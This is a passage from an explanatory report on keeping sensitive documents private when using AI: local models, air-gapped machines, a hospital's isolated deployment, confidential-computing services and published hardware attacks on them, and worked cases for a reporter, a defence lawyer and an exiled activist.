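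Models' answers rarely include a warning that they may be out of date, and many runtimes don't give the model today's date. Models can also mix old and new rules. Nowak and colleagues, who built the Bonn hospital's system, warn that models asked for medical billing codes from memory often mix different versions of the code list or invent plausible codes. Models seem likely to make the same mistakes with section numbers in a statute.

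The best remedy for a model's outdated knowledge is to give it the current text. A lawyer can save the latest version of a statute or a security guide, put it in the model's context, and tell the model to answer only from that. Questions that reveal nothing confidential, such as whether a new phone update fixes a known flaw, are better looked up on an ordinary computer. Saved copies also go stale, so each one needs a date on it.

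### What an air gap costs

An air-gapped computer is one that the user keeps off every network. In *Safe at Home*, a security professional's account of building one for Ollama, Binnie (2026) promises "total privacy". Keeping the computer offline does prevent most of the attacks described above, since nobody can send requests to Ollama over a network, pose as its update server or rebind a web address.

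The remaining flaws are those a file can trigger, for example in the PDF reader, the code that loads models, or how the operating system handles USB drives. These also go unpatched for longer, because someone has to carry over every update by hand. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks, and all of them used USB drives. Malware can arrive on the same drive as an update, hide stolen files there, and send them when someone plugs the drive into an internet-connected machine.

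Several habits reduce the risk:

- Carry files in on a write-once disc where possible. Malware on the offline computer can't add anything to a finished disc. A DVD holds most runtime installers, though not a 17 GB model.
- If only USB drives will do, use one for files coming in and another for files going out, and never swap them.
- Check each download on the connected computer, then again on the offline one.
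- Convert documents from strangers with Dangerzone before they cross.
- Never connect the computer "just to update it". Spyware that has been collecting files for months needs only a few minutes online to send them.

An air gap is probably worth this trouble for someone who handles a few very sensitive files and expects a capable attacker. Someone who transcribes interviews every day may be better off with a patched laptop whose firewall blocks the runtime's network access, because constantly transferring files to and from an offline machine could become the main danger.

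### A hospital that blocks the way out

Organisations that share a model among staff can't use an air gap, because people have to reach the server. University Hospital Bonn instead built a system that staff can reach but that can't connect to the internet. It runs on one server with eight graphics cards. Staff connect through Nginx, a web server that controls access, to Open WebUI, which provides the chat page. A runtime called vLLM serves the model, which in this trial was a compressed DeepSeek-R1. Prometheus and Grafana handle monitoring.

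Nowak and colleagues put these parts in separate network zones. The entry zone accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The chat page and the model sit in an inner zone with no route to the outside. An optional exit zone allows connections to a few fixed internal addresses, such as the directory that checks staff logins.

The automatic tests, which also cover the firewall rules, are the most useful part for maintenance. After installing a patch or changing the model, the hospital can rerun them to check whether the update has broken the isolation.

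This design would have limited the harm from the Open WebUI flaw but not prevented all of it. An outsider couldn't have used a stolen login token, because the entry zone rejects outside connections. But the malicious code ran in the user's browser, on a different computer, and could have sent chats out from there, so an isolated server still needs patches.

During the one-week trial in July 2025, the server generated about 25 tokens a second and never handled more than two requests at once. This is weak evidence of how it performs now that it serves a hospital with over 10,000 employees. The radiologists used ten prepared prompts and reported critical errors, meaning those that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. They reported none in six tasks, including translation and simplifying reports. Drafting a conclusion from the findings had the worst result, with 3 of the 16 people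 who tried it seeing at least one critical error. These results support using local models mainly to rework text the user supplies.

The hospital's officials set conditions that a newsroom could copy. The data protection officer required the system to delete chats after 30 days at most. The works council, which represents employees, agreed only if nobody collected statistics on individual use. Staff must also take a course before getting a login. The eight cards alone would cost at least $80,000 at the price Galois gave for such cards, but the hospital has published the whole package free, with versions for smaller models on a single consumer card.

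### Results that others can repeat

One advantage of falling behind on updates is that a local model stays the same until its user changes it. Hosted models can change under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023 on the same questions. Providers also retire old models. A group sorting 50,000 testimonies over a year needs the last thousand treated like the first, and a lawyer may have to show a court how a tool picked out documents.

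To repeat a result, the user needs the model's weights and a record of the runtime's version, the chat template, the prompts and the settings, including the random seed if the runtime lets them fix one. Even then, a different graphics card can change a few words. Updating the runtime can also change answers, so patching can make earlier results harder to repeat. One solution is to patch the machine used for current work and keep the old version, with its installer, on an offline machine used only to rerun finished analyses.

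### A maintenance calendar

Professional suppliers set deadlines for fixing flaws by severity. Determinate Systems, for example, promises its customers fixes within 7 days for critical flaws, 15 for high, 45 for medium and 90 for low, according to its *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard*. A freelancer can apply the first two deadlines to flaws that affect their own setup and fix less severe ones in a monthly session.

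The hours below are rough estimates for a careful person who isn't a specialist.

| Task | How often | Hours a year, ordinary laptop | Hours a year, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the runtime's release notes on any connected computer | Weekly, 10 minutes | 9 | 9 |
| Update the operating system and runtime, then check that `OLLAMA_HOST` hasn't changed | Monthly | 6 | 24 |
| Install an urgent patch | About four times a year, or once if air-gapped | 2 | 2 |
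| Compare newer models, rerun the acceptance test and replace saved legal and security guides | Every three months | 12 | 12 |
| Wipe the computer, reinstall from freshly checked downloads and review the threat model | Yearly | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **35** | **53** |

This upkeep takes about 40 minutes a week for an ordinary laptop and an hour for an air-gapped one. The yearly wipe has to wait if a lawsuit or investigation is likely. An office server takes longer, and needs a named person to look after it and someone to cover their holidays.

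Someone who doesn't have time to keep an offline system patched should at least use an ordinary laptop with automatic operating system updates and a firewall that blocks the model runtime from the network. This takes less than an hour to set up.

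## Deciding between a local model and the alternatives

Keeping a local model patched takes a non-specialist roughly 35 to 53 hours a year, so it makes sense to check first whether an easier option would protect the documents equally well. The alternatives are an ordinary hosted account, a hosted account whose contract forbids storing chats, a proxy that hides who is asking, a service that uses confidential computing, and doing the work without AI. They differ mainly in whom the user has to trust.

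| Option | Whom the user has to trust | Likeliest way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted account | The AI company, its suppliers, and the courts and agencies that can give it orders | Someone gets the saved chats through a legal demand, a leak or a stolen login |
| Zero retention by contract | The company, to store nothing | The contract has an exception, or a court orders the company to start storing chats |
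| Proxy | The proxy, to keep no record of who asked, and the AI company, with the text | The memo's own wording gives the user away |
| Confidential computing | The chip maker, the programmers who wrote the service, and whoever checks their code | Somebody breaks the hardware or exploits a bug before the chat takes place |
| Local model | The makers of the model and runtime, and the user's own upkeep | The user installs doctored software, or police seize a laptop full of old chats |
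| No AI | Anyone who helps to read or translate | The reader runs out of time and misses something |

With all six options, users also have to trust the device that holds the documents, because spyware on a reporter's laptop can read the memo.

A zero-retention contract protects against a later demand for data, because the company should have nothing left to hand over, but few freelancers can get one.

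A proxy passes the user's question to the AI company along with those of its other customers, so the company doesn't know who asked. That helps when only the asker's identity is sensitive, for example when an activist wants to know the penalty for an unlicensed protest. It helps much less with a leaked memo, because the AI company still receives the whole text. Investigators who asked the company which account uploaded it would get the proxy's name and then ask the proxy for its records. Some proxies accept Bitcoin, but Bitcoin payments are public, and an exchange that checked the buyer's passport can often link them to a person.

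Not using AI deserves more thought than it usually gets. A reporter can read a six-page memo in ten minutes, and properly checking an AI summary of it takes about as long.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing lets users check part of what the company promises. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, explains the idea in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*: it separates who runs the chip from who secures it. The AI company or its cloud host runs the server, while a chip maker such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia secures the part that handles the chats. A typical service works like this:

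1. The company publishes the source code of its server program. Anyone can build the program from that code and calculate its checksum, just as users do for a model file.
2. The company starts the program in a sealed part of the server, known as an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out everything else on the server, including the operating system and the administrators. It also records a checksum of the program it has just loaded.
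3. The user's device and the enclave each create temporary keys and use them to agree on a secret that an eavesdropper can't work out.
4. The enclave sends the device a report that contains the checksum. The processor signs the report with a secret key that traces back to the chip maker. The device verifies the signature and compares the checksum with that of the published code. This step is remote attestation.
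5. If the two match, the device encrypts the prompt and sends it. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

If an engineer secretly adds a line that saves every prompt, the altered program has a different checksum, so the user's device should refuse to send anything.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the design in *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025), which also requires proof that the Nvidia graphics chip is genuine and running in its confidential mode. They found that the design added negligible delay for models about the size of Qwen 32B or larger. Users can run much bigger models this way than on a laptop. Tinfoil, one company selling such a service, offers Kimi K3, which would need 1,400 GB of memory at home.

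Most users will never do the check in step 4 themselves. An app does it for them, and the company that runs the service usually wrote the app. If the service runs in a web browser, the company also sends fresh code at each visit and could in principle send one person a different version. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too heavy for an iPhone, partly addresses this problem. According to Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog by a security practitioner, Apple publishes every production version in a public log. Apple's devices talk only to servers running a version from that log, so outside researchers would be able to see a special version made for one target.

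The checksum also covers only what the processor measures. A program may later read other things, such as a settings file, that can change what it does. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws of this general kind in the system Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages, some of which broke its privacy protections. Meta patched them all before launch, but it had paid for a specialist audit, which a small company may not be able to afford.

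### Which services offer it

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the messaging app Signal, runs a chatbot called Confer that uses confidential computing. Maple and Tinfoil are similar services. In May 2026, Meta added Incognito Chat, which runs on AMD and Nvidia hardware, to its assistant, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). Incognito Chat handles only text, so a reporter with a scanned memo would have to extract the words first. Muffett, in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, quotes Marlinspike on his plan for Confer's technology to underpin Meta AI as well.

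Marlinspike told an interviewer that ChatGPT and Claude "are not operating private services" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). He compared talking to an ordinary chatbot to being in "a huge group chat", because the company stores and analyses what people type. He has a competing product to sell, but the retention periods and lawsuits described earlier support his claim about storage. He also thinks the big companies could build private services if they wanted to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have set out a design that would protect customers' prompts and also guard a company's model weights against theft, which gives AI companies their own reason to adopt it.

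### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken the protection on Intel and AMD servers several times since 2025, and some of the attacks cost very little. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes an attack that uses a small circuit board built from $159 worth of parts. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs physical access only once, for a few minutes, to fit the board between the processor and a memory module. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

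DDRop works because the processor can check that its memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date. The board makes the memory module reject new data and blocks the error message that would have alerted the processor. The processor later reads the old data, which decrypts normally. On servers with Intel's TDX protection, the researchers used this to copy another customer's private memory and then put everything back, so the victim saw no sign of it. They also started their own machine with a backdoor and overwrote its checksum with that of a trusted program. Intel's signed report then contained the trusted checksum, so a user's device would have accepted the backdoored machine in step 4.

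According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), copying another customer's memory worked only in TDX's default mode, but forging the checksum also worked in the stricter mode.

Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP protection. While the server sets up its defences, the attacker redirects the security processor's data to a device the attacker controls, so the setup appears to succeed but leaves critical protections off. Whoever controls the server can then read and change the protected memory, or forge the signed report. *SKYFALL* shows that someone who controls the server can also recover data that a protected machine has left in an AMD processor's cache. AMD has assigned that flaw the number CVE-2026-40671.

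An attacker can also misdirect the user without attacking the chip. The signed report proves that a genuine enclave is running the right program somewhere, but not that the user's connection ends there. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from passing on a genuine report while receiving the user's data on a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's system for WhatsApp among those affected.

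| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Control of a server with older DDR4 memory, and a $50 device fitted inside | Breaks the memory protection |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a server with current DDR5 memory, and second-hand lab equipment | Extracts secret keys and defeats Nvidia's attestation as well |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of a DDR5 server, and a $159 device fitted inside | Copies private memory and forges reports on Intel TDX |
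| Mior (2026) | Control of an AMD server's software | Reads or changes private memory, or forges reports |
| SKYFALL | Privileged software on an AMD server | Leaks data from protected machines |
| Diversion (2026) | A way to redirect the connection, and a compromised machine | Gets the user to send data to the wrong place |

Chip makers say they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's view that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not planning a fix for a physical attack on its servers. After Battering RAM, Intel noted that some of its processors have another encryption feature that gives extra protection, and urged customers to guard their machines, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers confirmed that no software update could fix that flaw. AMD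 responded to *TDXRay* (2026), a study of information leaking through patterns of memory use, by saying that programmers should write their software so that secret data doesn't affect which memory it reads, which leaves the job to whoever writes the AI service.

Schneier answers that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. He is right for AI chats, because people choose these services so that they don't have to trust the company running the servers, and that company or its host always has physical access to them. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three parties who could install the device: data-centre insiders, someone who intercepts the hardware in transit, and a government that compels the host to let it in.

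Still, these attacks are much harder than sending a subpoena. The attacker must first control the server, and usually has to attack while the user is chatting, because a well-designed service keeps no readable copy. A ministry that opens a leak inquiry after the story appears would get nothing from the company about last month's chats, whereas OpenAI might still have them. When The Hacker News reported on TEE.fail in October 2025, nobody had found evidence of its use outside the laboratory. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, argues that an attacker still needs a security bug or a company's active collusion, and that users can stop trusting a system once a bug is known. But researchers keep finding bugs, and a government that found one first would have no reason to announce it.

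All of these services also depend on ordinary encryption in transit, and eavesdroppers can still measure the size and timing of the traffic. Marlinspike replied "I don't know" when asked whether AI's recent advances in mathematics could break encryption (Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (2026)). He thought longer keys might be enough against a partial break. In the worst case, an agency that had recorded years of encrypted chats might be able to read them. Running a model offline avoids this risk because the chats are never sent over a network.

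### What support organisations advise

The Human Rights Foundation ranks local models highest among private AI tools for dissidents, followed by enclaves and then proxies. Its current toolkit, *AI for Individual Rights*, lists PayPerQ and Routstr as proxies and Maple and Tinfoil as encrypted services. For people who want to run a model themselves, it lists Ollama and LM Studio for computers, PocketPal for phones, and Atomic Chat for both. It also lists Locally AI for Apple devices, with the warning that outsiders can't inspect the app's code. Anyone who uses ordinary ChatGPT should type only what they wouldn't mind seeing published.

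This ranking measures how far the user's words travel. It doesn't count the risk of doctored software, or of a seized phone with the chats still on it, and those risks are greatest at the top of the list. The foundation also gives grants to Maple, so it isn't a neutral judge of that product. But its August 2026 newsletter is careful to describe Tinfoil's privacy as the company's claim, notes that it depends on the security of the enclaves, and adds that the Chinese models on offer may still repeat Communist Party propaganda. The toolkit says that agents "are not privacy tools" and advises running them on a separate device that holds nothing sensitive.

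Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* suggests Confer to people who dislike companies training on their conversations, but doesn't recommend it for protecting a source. It notes that people with the skills can check that Confer's server runs the published code. The free version uses a limited model that may decline questions on subjects censored in China, while the paid version offers other models. According to *Confer*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, the free plan allowed 20 messages a day in early 2026 and the paid one cost about $35 a month. For people who would rather work offline, the foundation names LM Studio and GPT4All.

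Access Now welcomes Maple and Confer as exceptions to the industry's usual practice. Others are more sceptical, especially about putting AI into private messaging. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for EFF, calls AI features that run entirely on the device "less concerning" and questions whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, by dkg, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that confidential computing has shaky foundations, particularly against a company as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in their chats should start with a local model. Even *Unmitigated Risk*, which supports confidential computing, concedes that the list of flaws grows every year and that the checking systems don't yet work at scale.

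LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, proposes that law firms run open-weight models on computers that they own and never connect to their network. The firm either sets up the machine online and then disconnects it, or carries the model files over from another computer. LexBlog calls this "a cleaner answer" to the duty of confidentiality than any cloud company's contract, because client information never leaves a machine the lawyer controls.

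That is a good argument about vendors, but burglars, police and the firm's own staff might still get access to the data. LexBlog also recommends the machine as a safe place to experiment with agents, because an attack there can't spread to client files. A firm loses that protection if it copies client files onto the machine for real work.

### A rough calculation

A simple formula can show how much the choice of AI service matters compared with the other risks. Every number below is invented, because nobody has measured how likely these risks are for journalists, lawyers or activists.

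Let d be the chance that somebody gets into the user's device over a year, and h the chance that the AI company discloses the documents, whether through a legal demand, a leak or a dishonest employee. The documents stay secret only if neither happens. The chance of exposure with a hosted service is therefore:

1 − (1 − d)(1 − h)

Using a local model removes the company from the calculation but adds a risk, s, that tampered or vulnerable local software exposes the documents. The chance of exposure becomes 1 − (1 − d)(1 − s). Suppose h is 2% and s is 1%.

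| Invented chance of device compromise (d) | Exposure with a hosted service | Exposure with a local model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Switching to a local model lowers the total risk by about one percentage point in both rows. That is a third of the total for someone whose device is fairly safe, but less than a tenth for someone whose device is vulnerable (top row). The person with the vulnerable device would do better to keep the hosted service and halve the risk to the device, which would bring the total down to 6.9%.

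Going local reduces the risk only if s is smaller than h, which isn't certain. Governments obtained chats from very few of OpenAI's users in 2025, so for an ordinary person h may well be smaller than the chance of installing a fake runtime. For a reporter who has just published a leaked memo, h is much higher. For confidential computing, the comparison is between s and the chance that somebody breaks the enclave or tampers with the app. It is unclear which is higher, and the answer probably depends on how well the user looks after their own machine.

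The formula assumes that d is the same either way, which often isn't true. A runtime that saves every chat gives police more to find. If going local raised d from 10% to just 11%, the total would be 11.9% and the benefit would be gone. Investigators who can no longer subpoena the AI company may raid the reporter's home instead. But a separate laptop that stays offline might cut d for those documents to 3%, which would bring the total to 4.0%. Most of that improvement comes from keeping the laptop offline rather than from changing where the model runs.

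The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, but a government that hacks somebody's phone is more likely than average to send the AI company legal demands about them too. In the extreme case, the company would disclose documents only when the attacker had already got into the device. The hosted risk would then be 10%, the same as d alone, and a local model would not reduce the user's risk.

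The formula also doesn't distinguish between a leak of one summary and a break-in that exposes every source the reporter has. It is useful only for finding out which number matters most.

### A reporter with leaked files and an IT desk

A newspaper reporter has 300 leaked documents from a ministry in her own country. Whether she should use a local model depends on the threat of a leak inquiry, in which investigators would look for copies anywhere, including on an AI company's servers.

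She should use a local model on a separate laptop that the IT desk sets up and keeps offline. The IT desk makes this a good choice because it can check the downloads, transfer updates to the laptop and make sure the disk is encrypted, which lowers both s and d. The laptop should stay at the office when she isn't using it, so that prosecutors probably have to deal with the newspaper's lawyers instead of taking it from her home. She can still use a hosted service for public background material, as long as her questions don't reveal the story.

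If the local model fails the acceptance test on documents like these, the newspaper could run a larger one on an isolated server. The next best option would be a confidential-computing service. If the ministry is a foreign one with little power over the AI company, a business account with zero retention may be good enough, and the IT desk should spend its time on her phone. Once the paper has published the documents in full, they no longer need to be kept off hosted services, but her notes and her source's messages still do.

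### A defence lawyer in a two-person office

Two criminal defence lawyers share an office and have no technical staff. They want help with transcripts, police reports and notes of what clients have told them. The deciding threat is that a client's confidences reach an outside company, which could leak them. Sharing them could also let prosecutors argue that the client has lost the privilege. The lawyers' own prompts have a strong claim to protection as work product even on a hosted service, so the legal risk is moderate. But a leak can't be undone, and the lawyers would answer for it to both their regulator and the client.

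An isolated machine like the one LexBlog describes suits them. They are unlikely to install every security patch on time, which matters much less on a computer that nobody can reach over a network. They should work on copies of one case at a time, keep the runtime's tools switched off, and shut the computer down every evening. Transcription is a good first task. A hosted service will give better-informed answers to legal questions that contain no client facts.

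If a court order or an agreement with prosecutors bars some of the evidence from AI systems, that material can't go into any AI model, including a local one.

If neither lawyer will spend about an hour a week on the machine, they are better off with a business account that forbids the provider from training on their data or storing it. They should still check the contract, and ask clients first when the information is especially sensitive. Confidential computing might also suit them, since the company never receives text it can read. The company's access to readable text was central to Judge Rakoff's finding that Heppner's chats weren't confidential. But none of the rulings described earlier considered such a service, so a lawyer who relied on it would be making a new argument with the client's secrets at stake.

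### An exiled activist who has only a phone

An activist who has left her country uses one phone to keep in touch with people at home. She wants to use AI to translate reports, draft appeals and sort testimonies. The threat of spyware on the phone matters most to her choice, because it would expose her messages and AI chats whichever service she picked.

A local model is a poor choice for her, even though the Human Rights Foundation lists it first. A phone can run only a small model, which will probably translate less common languages badly, and the app would store her chats on the device most likely to be hacked or searched. Someone could also send her a doctored "private AI" app.

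For public reports and drafts, she should use a confidential-computing service. One such service, Maple, lets people pay in Bitcoin and open an account without an email address, though how she buys the Bitcoin may still identify her. She should reach the app through the company's own website, delete chats when she finishes with them, and choose a model from outside China if her work concerns China. She shouldn't put names or testimonies from people at home into any AI tool on her phone. A trusted organisation with a capable computer can process them, and she should then avoid keeping them on the phone. She will gain more from installing every update, turning on Lockdown Mode if she has an iPhone, and protecting her accounts with passkeys than from any choice of chatbot.

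If she had a second-hand laptop with 16 GB of memory, she could instead run a local model offline and move the testimonies off the phone, ideally with a support group helping her set it up. Before travelling anywhere that officials might search her, or if the country she lives in began cooperating with the government she fled, she should remove the AI apps and their chats from the phone and work without AI until she was somewhere safer.
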